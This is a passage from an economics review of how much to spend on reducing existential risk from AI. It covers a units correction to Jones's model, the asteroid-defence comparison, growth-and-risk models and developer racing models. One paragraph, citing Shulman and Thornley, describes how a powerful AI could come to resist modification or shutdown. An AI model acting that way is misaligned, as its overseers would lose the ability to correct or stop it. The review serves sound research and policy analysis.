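A mismatch of units makes all these shares too high, as a check on the baseline shows. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that in the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. American GDP is about $85,000 a person. At $10 million a life, a cut of a quarter of a percentage point is worth $25,000 a person. The first dollars spent reduce risk more than the average dollar, but even at their rate, $85,000 would buy only about $35,000 worth of safety. A planner with these inputs should spend nothing, rather than 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years.

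The mismatch arises because s is a share of income in every year of the period. Jones builds T into α, so all ten years of spending help to lower the risk. But he measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with the utility of a single year, leaving out the consumption that people give up in the other nine. Jones's informal argument in the introduction avoids this problem. There he spreads a willingness to pay of $100,000 over two decades and finds that removing the whole risk could be worth at most about 5 percent of GDP a year.

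Counting the sacrifice in all ten years makes safety ten times as expensive. A risk ten times as high would exactly offset this, so the ten-year results in the table are correct for initial risks ten times those stated. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP is right for a 10 percent risk of extinction, and 8.3 percent for a 5 percent risk. With baseline effectiveness, spending is worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. If the planner counts one future generation, a 1 percent risk justifies spending about 2.7 percent of GDP rather than 29.5 percent. The cautious estimate falls from 1.8 percent to 0.18 percent a year. In the simulations, the planner would spend something in only about 15 percent of the main draws, and in about half when the risk can reach 10 percent.

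In the abstract of his published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones puts justified spending at 1 percent of GDP or more in most of the cases considered. In a Stanford GSB article (2026), he argues that even a 1 percent risk would warrant economically large action. That can be true only if safety work is more effective than his baseline assumes, or if people care about later generations.

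Many experts put the risk well above 1 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. These estimates would support budgets of 8 to 16 percent of GDP if they referred to the next decade, but they do not. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also warns that survey wording and the way people handle small probabilities can bias the answers. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the questions take an existential-risk perspective. The risk estimate matters more after the count is corrected, because 1 percent is no longer enough.

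### How much safety the money would buy

No evidence can determine the value of ξ, because nobody has spent even a thousandth of a year's GDP on AI safety and seen what happened to the risk. The baseline seems to understate the effect of small sums, since it implies that $100 billion would remove about a quarter of 1 percent of the removable risk. In a field where little work has been done, the first few billion dollars could plausibly remove far more than that. Jones's curve cannot represent returns that start high and fall quickly, because its returns halve only after each additional year's GDP is spent.

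Gan's calibration, in which eight months of safety work halve all later hazard, is at the other extreme. Eight months would cost about half a billion dollars at Anthropic's rate of spending on safety compute in the first half of 2026. In Jones's baseline, about $30 trillion removes only a quarter of the risk. If each half a billion dollars halved the removable risk, Jones's planner would spend only about $7 billion over the decade, even after the correction for units, because almost no removable risk would be left. The optimal budget can therefore be small either because spending barely reduces the risk or because a little spending removes most of it. Jones's range for ξ excludes the second case, since it stops at 99 percent for a year's GDP.

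Another problem with the largest budgets is what the money would pay for. At 15.8 percent of GDP, the United States would spend well over $4 trillion a year. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1 percent of GDP in 2025, so even a 1 percent safety budget would have matched it. Few people have the training to do this research, and a sudden increase in funding would probably raise their pay before it raised their output. Jones's model omits this constraint. In it, a dollar spent in the first year has the same effect as one spent in the tenth, although a real programme would need years to train people and build laboratories.

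### Covid-19 and asteroids

Jones supports his large figures by comparing AI risk to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly by staying home and doing less. If a catastrophe from AI is at least as likely to kill someone as Covid-19 was, similar spending might be reasonable. In a 2020 paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would pay 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44 percent.

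The comparison with the pandemic shows that rich societies can accept a large economic loss when many lives are in danger, but it gives little guidance on the right amount. Jones notes that the pandemic was short and that nobody thinks losing 4 percent of GDP was optimal. The 0.3 percent is also the death rate that remained after people had changed their behaviour, so it does not measure how much the lost output reduced the risk of death. At today's incomes, 4 percent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If a life is worth $10 million, that loss is worthwhile once it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.034 percentage points. Staying home had a fairly predictable effect on infection, but no one knows how much a given AI safety budget would lower the risk.

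In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) argues that Covid-19 is a poor guide to spending on preventing extinction, because people who stayed home protected themselves first, while each country's efforts to prevent extinction protect everyone. Chevalier looks instead at defence against asteroids. The United States spent less than $2 billion on it from 2015 to 2024, including a successful test in 2022 that changed an asteroid's path. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the risk, which would have lowered the chance of a strike that wiped out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that would have prevented about 4,000 expected deaths. Even at a generous total cost of $3 billion, the country paid about $0.75 million per expected death prevented, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses.

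If a life is valued at $0.75 million, Jones's baseline planner would spend nothing, even without the correction for units. But what governments pay is weak evidence of what they should pay. Chevalier accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly, and offers two explanations for the low figure. People may consider extinction less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may want protection but find tiny probabilities hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, because in a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

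Spending on asteroid risk also illustrates free-riding. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects the problem to be worse for AI, because a country that restricts AI gives up immediate economic gains. If the United States did so, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks. Jones's model has a single planner, so it cannot represent how countries respond to one another. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so a budget based only on American lives leaves out most of the lives that the spending would protect.

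### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments can assess safety measures without deciding on a share of GDP for the whole field. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies already use for safety rules. They do not want to base policy on longtermism, the view that the long-run future deserves particular weight. One prominent longtermist argument implies that governments should impose extreme burdens on people today for minuscule reductions in existential risk, a policy most voters would reject.

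Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of three risks over the next century: 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of a population of up to 9 billion. So an American has, on average, about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They recognise that the risk may not be constant and that the AI estimate is the most speculative. Ord's figure for AI alone works out at about 1 percent a decade, the same as Jones's baseline.

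If a life is valued at $10 million, lowering every American's risk of death by a hundredth of a percentage point is worth $340 billion. A government can compare that value with the cost of a particular measure, and Shulman and Thornley conclude that many available measures are worth their cost. For pandemics, they list better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories. Their approach still requires an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk, but that estimate is easier to check for a specific project than for spending equal to a year's GDP. They expect a policy based on this comparison to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy.

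In his slides, Jones proposes spending less than the paper's averages. He considers it straightforward to justify a third of 1 percent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. To meet the usual standard, that spending must prevent 10,000 expected American deaths a year, which means cutting the annual probability of extinction by about 3 in 100,000. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, it would prevent only about 4,000. It would meet the standard if the initial risk were 3 percent, or if the first $100 billion achieved three times as much as the baseline assumes. This is far easier to defend than spending 8 or 16 percent of GDP, and it would still be a huge increase on current spending.

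Justin Wolfers, an economist at the University of Michigan, brought the argument to a wider audience in September 2026 with the essay *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Wolfers (2026), in *Behind Every Number is a Person*, summarises it with a comparison to airbags. Americans spend about $6 billion a year on airbags, which save roughly 5,000 lives, worth $50 billion at the official value per life. Wolfers applies the same reasoning to AI and cites Jones for a conservative budget of 1 percent of GDP, more than $300 billion a year.

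Crash records make it possible to estimate that airbags cost $1.2 million for each life saved. A $300 billion AI safety budget would have to prevent 30,000 expected deaths a year to break even, and there would be no records to show whether it did. The airbag analogy explains why people should pay for protection they will probably never need, but it cannot support the 1 percent figure, which comes from Jones's model and has the same problem with units.

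In a follow-up, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that the country should be more willing to lose its bet on AI, because the money invested so far amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Quadrillions is a fair estimate for the lives at stake, since 340 million American lives at $10 million each come to $3.4 quadrillion. All 8 billion people at the same value per life come to $80 quadrillion, so a loss in the quintillions has to include future generations or an enormous amount of lost growth.

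### If safety means slower AI

Jones's model assumes that spending on AI safety does not slow AI. Income follows a fixed path, and the danger arrives after T years however much the planner spends. Lashkari doubts that safety spending and the pace of AI are separable, because most of the safety measures that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 would also affect development. A measure that delays AI has the costs and benefits of a pause, which a budget expressed as a share of GDP does not include.

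The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, raised a stronger version of this objection in *I think we will be ok*. He writes that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement drastically, and that society will not do so because AI is too valuable. If he is right, φ is close to zero for anything money can buy, and the planner again faces the choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* between growth and survival. Gans may dismiss safety research too quickly, but no one has shown that it will work on systems far more capable than today's.

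Gans also thinks the value of AI reduces the danger. In his scenario, a superintelligent AI kills people because it believes they threaten its existence. But people have no reason to threaten something so useful to them, so the AI would have a motive to kill them only if it stopped being economically valuable.

This reasoning holds for AI in general but not for any particular system, because developers routinely retrain valuable models and replace them with better ones. Shulman and Thornley describe how a powerful AI with almost any goal could learn that letting people modify it or switch it off is a poor way to achieve that goal. The argument also leaves out people who use AI to cause harm, a danger that Gans considers more pressing and that Jones includes in the risk he models. Gans gives a reason to lower δ₀ but not to set it to zero.

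## Whether faster technological growth raises or lowers total risk

Jones's two papers on AI assume that a world without advanced AI is safe. But if existing technologies already threaten humanity, slowing down also means living with those threats for longer. On this basis, Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, argue that faster technological progress can make humanity safer as well as richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk. An earlier version (2024) went further and called the trade-off between growth and survival typically illusory.

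### Richer societies want more safety

The argument builds on two earlier models. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. If the value of a year of life rises quickly enough as people get richer, society moves researchers toward saving lives and accepts slower growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change a "pivot to safety". Jones also describes a "Russian roulette" model, in which each new technology might kill everyone. If risk aversion, γ, is above 1, the planner eventually stops developing technology.

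Aschenbrenner applied the same idea to the survival of civilisation, first in a draft written at Columbia University, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019), and then in a 2020 report with the same title (Aschenbrenner, 2020). Scientists in the model improve either consumption or safety technology, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε / H^η,

where C is consumption, H is the output of safety goods and δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. If C and H both double, the hazard rate changes by a factor of 2^(ε−η). When ε is somewhat larger than η, growth raises the danger until people are rich enough to move many scientists into safety, and the danger then falls. When ε is much larger, no division of scientists can prevent a catastrophe. In the intermediate case, faster growth raises the risk at first but improves the chance of long-run survival, because society spends fewer years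 becoming rich enough to buy safety.

### Fewer years at each level of technology

The 2024 version starts without any safety policy. The hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, so all the danger is state risk, which accrues for each year spent at a given level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner take the cumulative risk over all future time, X, and rewrite it as a sum over levels of technology:

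X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where Ȧ is the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises each year. Moving up by a small amount dA takes dA/Ȧ years, so each level adds its hazard rate times the years that the world spends there. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year over a stretch of technology that takes ten years to cross. That stretch adds 0.02 to X. Crossing it in five years adds only 0.01.

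This holds even when progress leads into greater danger. A sudden leap forward raises the yearly hazard, so people alive at the time see the world become riskier. But the world would have reached the more dangerous levels anyway, and the leap skips the years it would have spent getting there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (January 2025) conclude that, in this model, concern for the short term, but not for the long term, can justify slowing technology down.

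A temporary acceleration lowers total risk only if the total is finite, which requires the hazard rate to fall toward zero eventually. If it never does, catastrophe is certain with or without the acceleration. Permanent stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because it holds the hazard rate at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been lower then, but humanity would have to go through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if this were repeated enough times, one of the standoffs would end in disaster.

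A stagnant world could last a very long time before a catastrophe. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, it has a 90 percent chance of surviving another century and a 37 percent chance of surviving another thousand years. The rate might be much lower, because AI is the largest risk in Toby Ord's estimates, and most of that risk would presumably come from systems that nobody has built yet. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations could therefore reasonably think stagnation safer, even though it is fatal in the long run.

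### Why risk might rise and then fall

So far the model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and they actually consume

C = A × x,

where x is the share they keep, between 0 and 1. The rest goes on safety spending or is lost through bans on risky but productive technologies. The hazard rate is

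δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

so α measures how strongly danger rises with technology, and β how strongly it responds to the share that people keep.

The model assumes that β is greater than α, and the simulation sets α to 1 and β to 2. With these values, if technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share, x, the hazard rate doubles. If they instead keep the amount they consume constant, x halves, which divides the doubled hazard rate by four, to half its original level. So growth always allows people to become safer without becoming poorer. If β were smaller than α, they could stay safe only by letting consumption shrink toward zero.

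At first the planner gives up no consumption, because people are poor and value more of it highly, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once sacrifices begin, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v,

where v is the expected value of humanity's future. The left side is the gain from raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra danger.

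Long-run survival is possible only if risk aversion, γ, is greater than 1. In that case, the ceiling on utility also limits v. As consumption grows, the left side shrinks, so the hazard rate must shrink too. At γ = 1.5, the hazard rate eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. Total risk is then finite, and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. At γ = 1, the value of the future keeps rising, and the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep total risk finite. With the simulation's other inputs, each doubling of the time elapsed eventually halves the chance of having survived. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero.

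Even then, humanity may not be likely to last. At γ = 1.5 the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4 percent a year, but at γ = 1.1 it falls by only about 0.1 percent. Growth also has to stay fast. If technology in the simulation grew as a power of time rather than exponentially, it would have to grow faster than t⁵ for humanity to have any chance of lasting.

Economists call a curve that rises and then falls with income a Kuznets curve. Nancy Stokey derived one for pollution in 1998 from a very similar damage function. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the curve starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent around 2049 and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard rate from a figure that the economist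 Nicholas Stern used in 2007 and chose the timing of the peak to make the graph clear, so these figures are not forecasts.

In this model, almost all potential consumption eventually goes to safety, compared with 15.8 percent of GDP in Jones's baseline. Technology grows by 2 percent a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 percent, because the share of potential consumption left after safety spending shrinks by 1.2 percent a year.

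Before the peak, the planner spends nothing on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider this potentially unappealing and note that safety spending would start earlier if the first dollars were extremely effective. With their inputs, the planner at today's level of wealth would start spending only if the hazard rate were above roughly 0.25 percent a year. This is close to the threshold for Jones's planner, which is a risk of 2.4 percent over ten years once the units are corrected. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since both thresholds depend on guesses about how well safety spending works.

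A planner who expects faster growth also protects the future more strictly now, because a richer future is worth more. A permanent rise in technology has about the same effect on policy as an equal proportional fall in the planner's discount rate.

The total benefit of acceleration is nevertheless small. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology leapt forward by ten years today, the yearly hazard would jump by about a fifth, and the chance of long-run survival would rise from 65 to about 65.7 percent. Even in their model, which favours progress, lowering the hazard rate by a tenth at every future date would help more, raising the chance of survival to about 68 percent, roughly four times the improvement.

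### Thorstad's criticism of the time of perils

If risk follows this rising and falling curve, humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this, and the value of safety work depends heavily on whether he is right. If the risk of extinction were 20 percent in every century, humanity would expect to last about five centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add one more. But if the risk will soon fall close to zero, surviving this century could secure an enormous future.

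According to a summary of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils but does not accept it. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, consumption is the source of danger, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. Engineered viruses, for example, would be just as deadly if people consumed less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that they believe their newer model is robust to this criticism. In that model, danger does rise with technology for any given share x. But replacing x with C/A gives

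δ = δ̄ × C^β / A^(β−α),

which has the same form as the 2020 equation, with technology in the place of safety goods. More consumption raises the danger, and better technology lowers it if consumption stays the same. The reply therefore succeeds only if giving up consumption really does buy protection from dangerous technology, and if technological progress makes that protection easier to afford. This is plausible for pandemics, because money buys vaccines and monitoring. It is less clear what money would buy in the case of AI far more capable than people, apart from a ban, which the model also counts as consumption given up.

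### When speed raises the risk

Some protection depends on the passage of time rather than on wealth or technology. Negotiating a treaty, for instance, takes years however fast laboratories work. Faster growth can therefore raise total risk, because dangerous technology arrives before the protection that would have made it tolerable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a hazard rate of A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1+t)² whatever happens to A. If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1+t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

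Faster technological growth can also be dangerous in itself, because each advance carries transition risk, as when someone first runs an experiment with unknown consequences. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper on compute, applies the distinction between state risk and transition risk to AI. A deployed model poses state risk because the longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows creates transition risk. Pausing training stops the transition risk for as long as the pause lasts, but the state risk continues.

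Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by multiplying the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of technological progress. Doubling that speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time each step takes, so the risk from each step is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). At ζ = 1, speed doesn't change this risk, as in Jones's Russian roulette model and, on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reading, *The A.I. Dilemma*. If ζ is above 1, taking several steps at once is more dangerous than taking them one after another. That could be true of AI if faster progress gave developers less time to learn from one model before training the next.

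Many technologies probably carry both state risk and transition risk. Suppose the state risk is 0.1 percent a year. Suppose also that the transition risk of each step is 0.1 percent at a speed of one step a year, and rises in proportion to speed (ζ = 2).

| Steps a year | State risk per step | Transition risk per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
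| 2 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.025% | 0.4% | 0.425% |

In this example, one step a year is safest. If the state risk were four times as high, two steps a year would be safest. The 2025 version states more generally that when transition risk rises more than in proportion to speed, the safest growth rate can be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes this passage and concludes that slowing down usually raises total risk. That doesn't follow, because the result doesn't show whether the world is currently moving faster or slower than the safest rate.

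Faster growth is more likely to lower total risk when safety policy is good. In the 2024 version, once safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, this limit is 5. The limit is this high because the model assumes that the same safety spending protects against every experiment under way at the time. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses fits this assumption, as would a test for deception that worked on any AI model. Safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not fit it, and neither do the staff needed to examine each new AI model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of transition risk.

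The argument from wealth also fails if governments don't use their wealth for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer, and cite Shulman and Thornley's view that current policy is far from optimal. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that fear of rivals can drive spending on war and dangerous technology no matter how rich countries become. Growiec and Prettner add that if an AI's values become fixed before people recognise that growth is raising the risk, the response the model predicts may never come.

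Without that response, the simpler argument about spending fewer years at each level still applies to state risk, but there is much less reason to expect the hazard rate to fall toward zero. If it never does, a temporary acceleration cannot prevent a catastrophe.

### Speeding up AI alone

None of these results shows that faster AI progress is safer. They apply when everything that affects the hazard rate accelerates together, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that they do not cover bringing some technologies forward without the others. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may lower pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of research. Gan likewise notes that their model treats technology as one-dimensional, so it can help determine how fast to go but not how to divide resources between safety and capability.

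Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* ignores this limit. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than 20 means less time exposed to the risks, so slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. This holds only if the danger is mostly state risk and the safety measures for each step arrive as quickly as the steps do.

Suppose instead that AI progress doubles in speed while safety research continues at its old pace. The world then spends half as long at each level of capability, but reaches it after half as many years of safety work. If protection is proportional to those years, the hazard rate at each level doubles and state risk is unchanged. If protection grows more than proportionally, even state risk rises.

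In Gan's calibration, each month of safety work cuts later hazard by about 8 percent. Reaching a given capability level after nine months rather than 18 would therefore make the hazard at that level about 2.2 times as high. Even if the time spent at that level were also halved, the state risk would be about 9 percent higher, and the transition risk would more than double.

AI could also speed up safety research. How much this would balance the acceleration depends on how much of the new research capacity goes to safety and how well AI systems do the work. In the simulation, the growth in wealth that is supposed to pay for safety takes decades to bring the hazard rate down, whereas developers may be only months away from systems with dangerous new capabilities.

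A forum post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suggests that speeding through the dangerous period probably stops being a good idea if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. A high peak is a reason to slow down if it consists largely of transition risk, or if protection needs time. Height alone is not a reason, since avoiding a year of higher risk is worth more. The post proposes lowering the peak instead, by spending a larger share of resources on safety without slowing growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion allows for this, because they favour well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress.

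Their model also does not support leaving AI unregulated. In the model, humanity survives because safety policy becomes ever stricter, and a primary benefit of growth is that it brings strict policy sooner. They note that their paper does not support the view that x should never fall far below 1.

The Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh emphasises what kind of technology grows. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), he treats extinction risk as rising with dangerous capability and falling with defensive capacity, which for AI includes alignment research, evaluations and monitoring. Growth raises the risk if capability grows faster than defence. Leigh expects this to happen without intervention, because safety work has externalities.

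## How competition between developers divides resources between speed and safety

The planners in most of the models so far bear all the losses their decisions cause, but a company racing to build powerful AI bears only part of the damage from a catastrophe and may miss out on a large reward if a competitor finishes first. Economists have modelled patent races since the 1970s, and the AI versions add a danger that grows when developers hurry.

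### Cutting precautions to finish first

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report that models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

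A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows any capability, even its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is a greater chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, the gain and the cost are equal, so

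s = µ/(en),

or full safety if this is above 1. More teams mean less safety because each team is less likely to have won anyway, and so has less to lose from the added danger. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take full precautions. Five teams choose s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity falls by half, the five teams choose 0.8 and the chance is 20 percent.

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous. The table applies the report's formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

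| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it must give up enough safety to stop the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams, so a lead of 0.1 at full enmity (e = 1) leaves a 90 percent chance of disaster.

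More teams lower the chance of disaster in one case, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

The 2013 model's result on information about rivals is less secure than its result on the number of teams. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities usually lowers the danger, except in a fiercely contested race where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. The teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn about a rival to reward its restraint.

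### When cheaper computing power makes the race safer

Teams in the 2013 report cannot change their capability, but real developers buy much of theirs. Jensen and colleagues let each developer buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × X_p^β and s = A × X_s^α / p^θ.

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, A and B set how productive that compute is, and α and β set how quickly its returns diminish. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The odds that it avoids a disaster are s, so s = 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes to achieve as performance rises.

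Suppose compute gets cheaper and a developer with s = 9 buys four times as much for both safety and performance. If α and β are both one half, performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would also double the odds of a safe outcome, but higher performance divides them by 2^θ. At θ = 0.5, the odds rise to 12.7 and the chance of disaster falls from 10 to 7 percent. At θ = 2, the odds fall to 4.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 18 percent. The effect changes direction at θ = α/β. When identical developers compete, more expensive compute makes them safer only if θ is above that value, so a tax on chips improves safety only if safety gets harder fast enough as systems improve. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI.

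Subsidies can also make the race either safer or more dangerous. If the prize doesn't grow with performance, a very large subsidy to one developer can push the chance of disaster as low as a government likes, because the developer then has enough money both to win and to be careful. A small subsidy may only increase speed. If safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, helping the more productive developer is usually better, since a closer race tempts both developers to take less care. If safety reduces performance only slightly, helping the weaker developer can be better. Subsidising a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually makes the race safer, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more cautious often makes it more dangerous. A government would therefore need to know a good deal about the developers and the technology before it could expect a modest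 subsidy to help.

### Splitting a fixed pool among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects the division of resources between speed and safety. AGI is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry puts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

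A much simpler toy model produces the same pattern. Each of n equal firms puts a share a of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its speed divided by the industry's total speed, and if it wins, the probability of catastrophe is a. Safe AGI gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0, while a catastrophe gives every firm −1. In equilibrium, a = (n − 1)/(3n − 1).

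| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Expected payoff from racing | Expected payoff from dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 27% | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.29 |

The last column holds the rivals' choices constant. The share for speed rises for the same reason as in the 2013 report. Extra speed always improves a firm's chance of winning, but the extra danger matters only if that firm wins, which is less likely when it has many rivals.

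The example also has what Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call a critical market size. With more than three firms, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each still races because a firm that drops out loses its chance at the prize and still suffers if a rival causes the catastrophe. Dziuda writes in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". On this account, an executive can sincerely warn about AI while investing billions in it, and can ask for regulation because a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

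*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a model of when to invest. It describes a "suicide region", a range of conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. The region widens as a shared catastrophe becomes more costly. The toy example matches this only in part. If a catastrophe costs each firm 2 instead of 1, three firms now race at a loss, but they put 18 percent into speed instead of 25 percent. In the investment model, well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe deployment. This makes sense because a firm can avoid liability by holding back, but it cannot avoid a catastrophe that a rival causes.

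The effect of extra resources also depends on whether the market is above the critical size. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical size, firms put enough of the extra resources into safety that the danger falls, but above it the danger rises. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger in an industry of two or three developers and reduce it in a crowded one. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect of cheaper compute depends instead on the technology, so a regulator would have reason to check both conditions.

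Dziuda suggests both reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Mergers would reduce the number, but she also says that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, so a merger that made the race safer could still harm consumers or slow innovation. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a publicly supported project that puts safety first could also help, even though it adds a competitor, because it offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful.

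A private firm can sometimes have the same effect by committing to spend less on speed. In the toy example with two firms, suppose one firm commits to spending 10 percent on speed instead of 20. The other firm's best response is then to spend about 15 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 20 to 13 percent, the committed firm's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's rises to 0.38. The commitment has to be binding, because once the rival has cut its spending, the first firm would do better by raising its own spending on speed to about 18 percent.

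### Pausing when a rival can respond

Firms that choose only once cannot make their restraint depend on whether others show restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms could restrain each other without a government.

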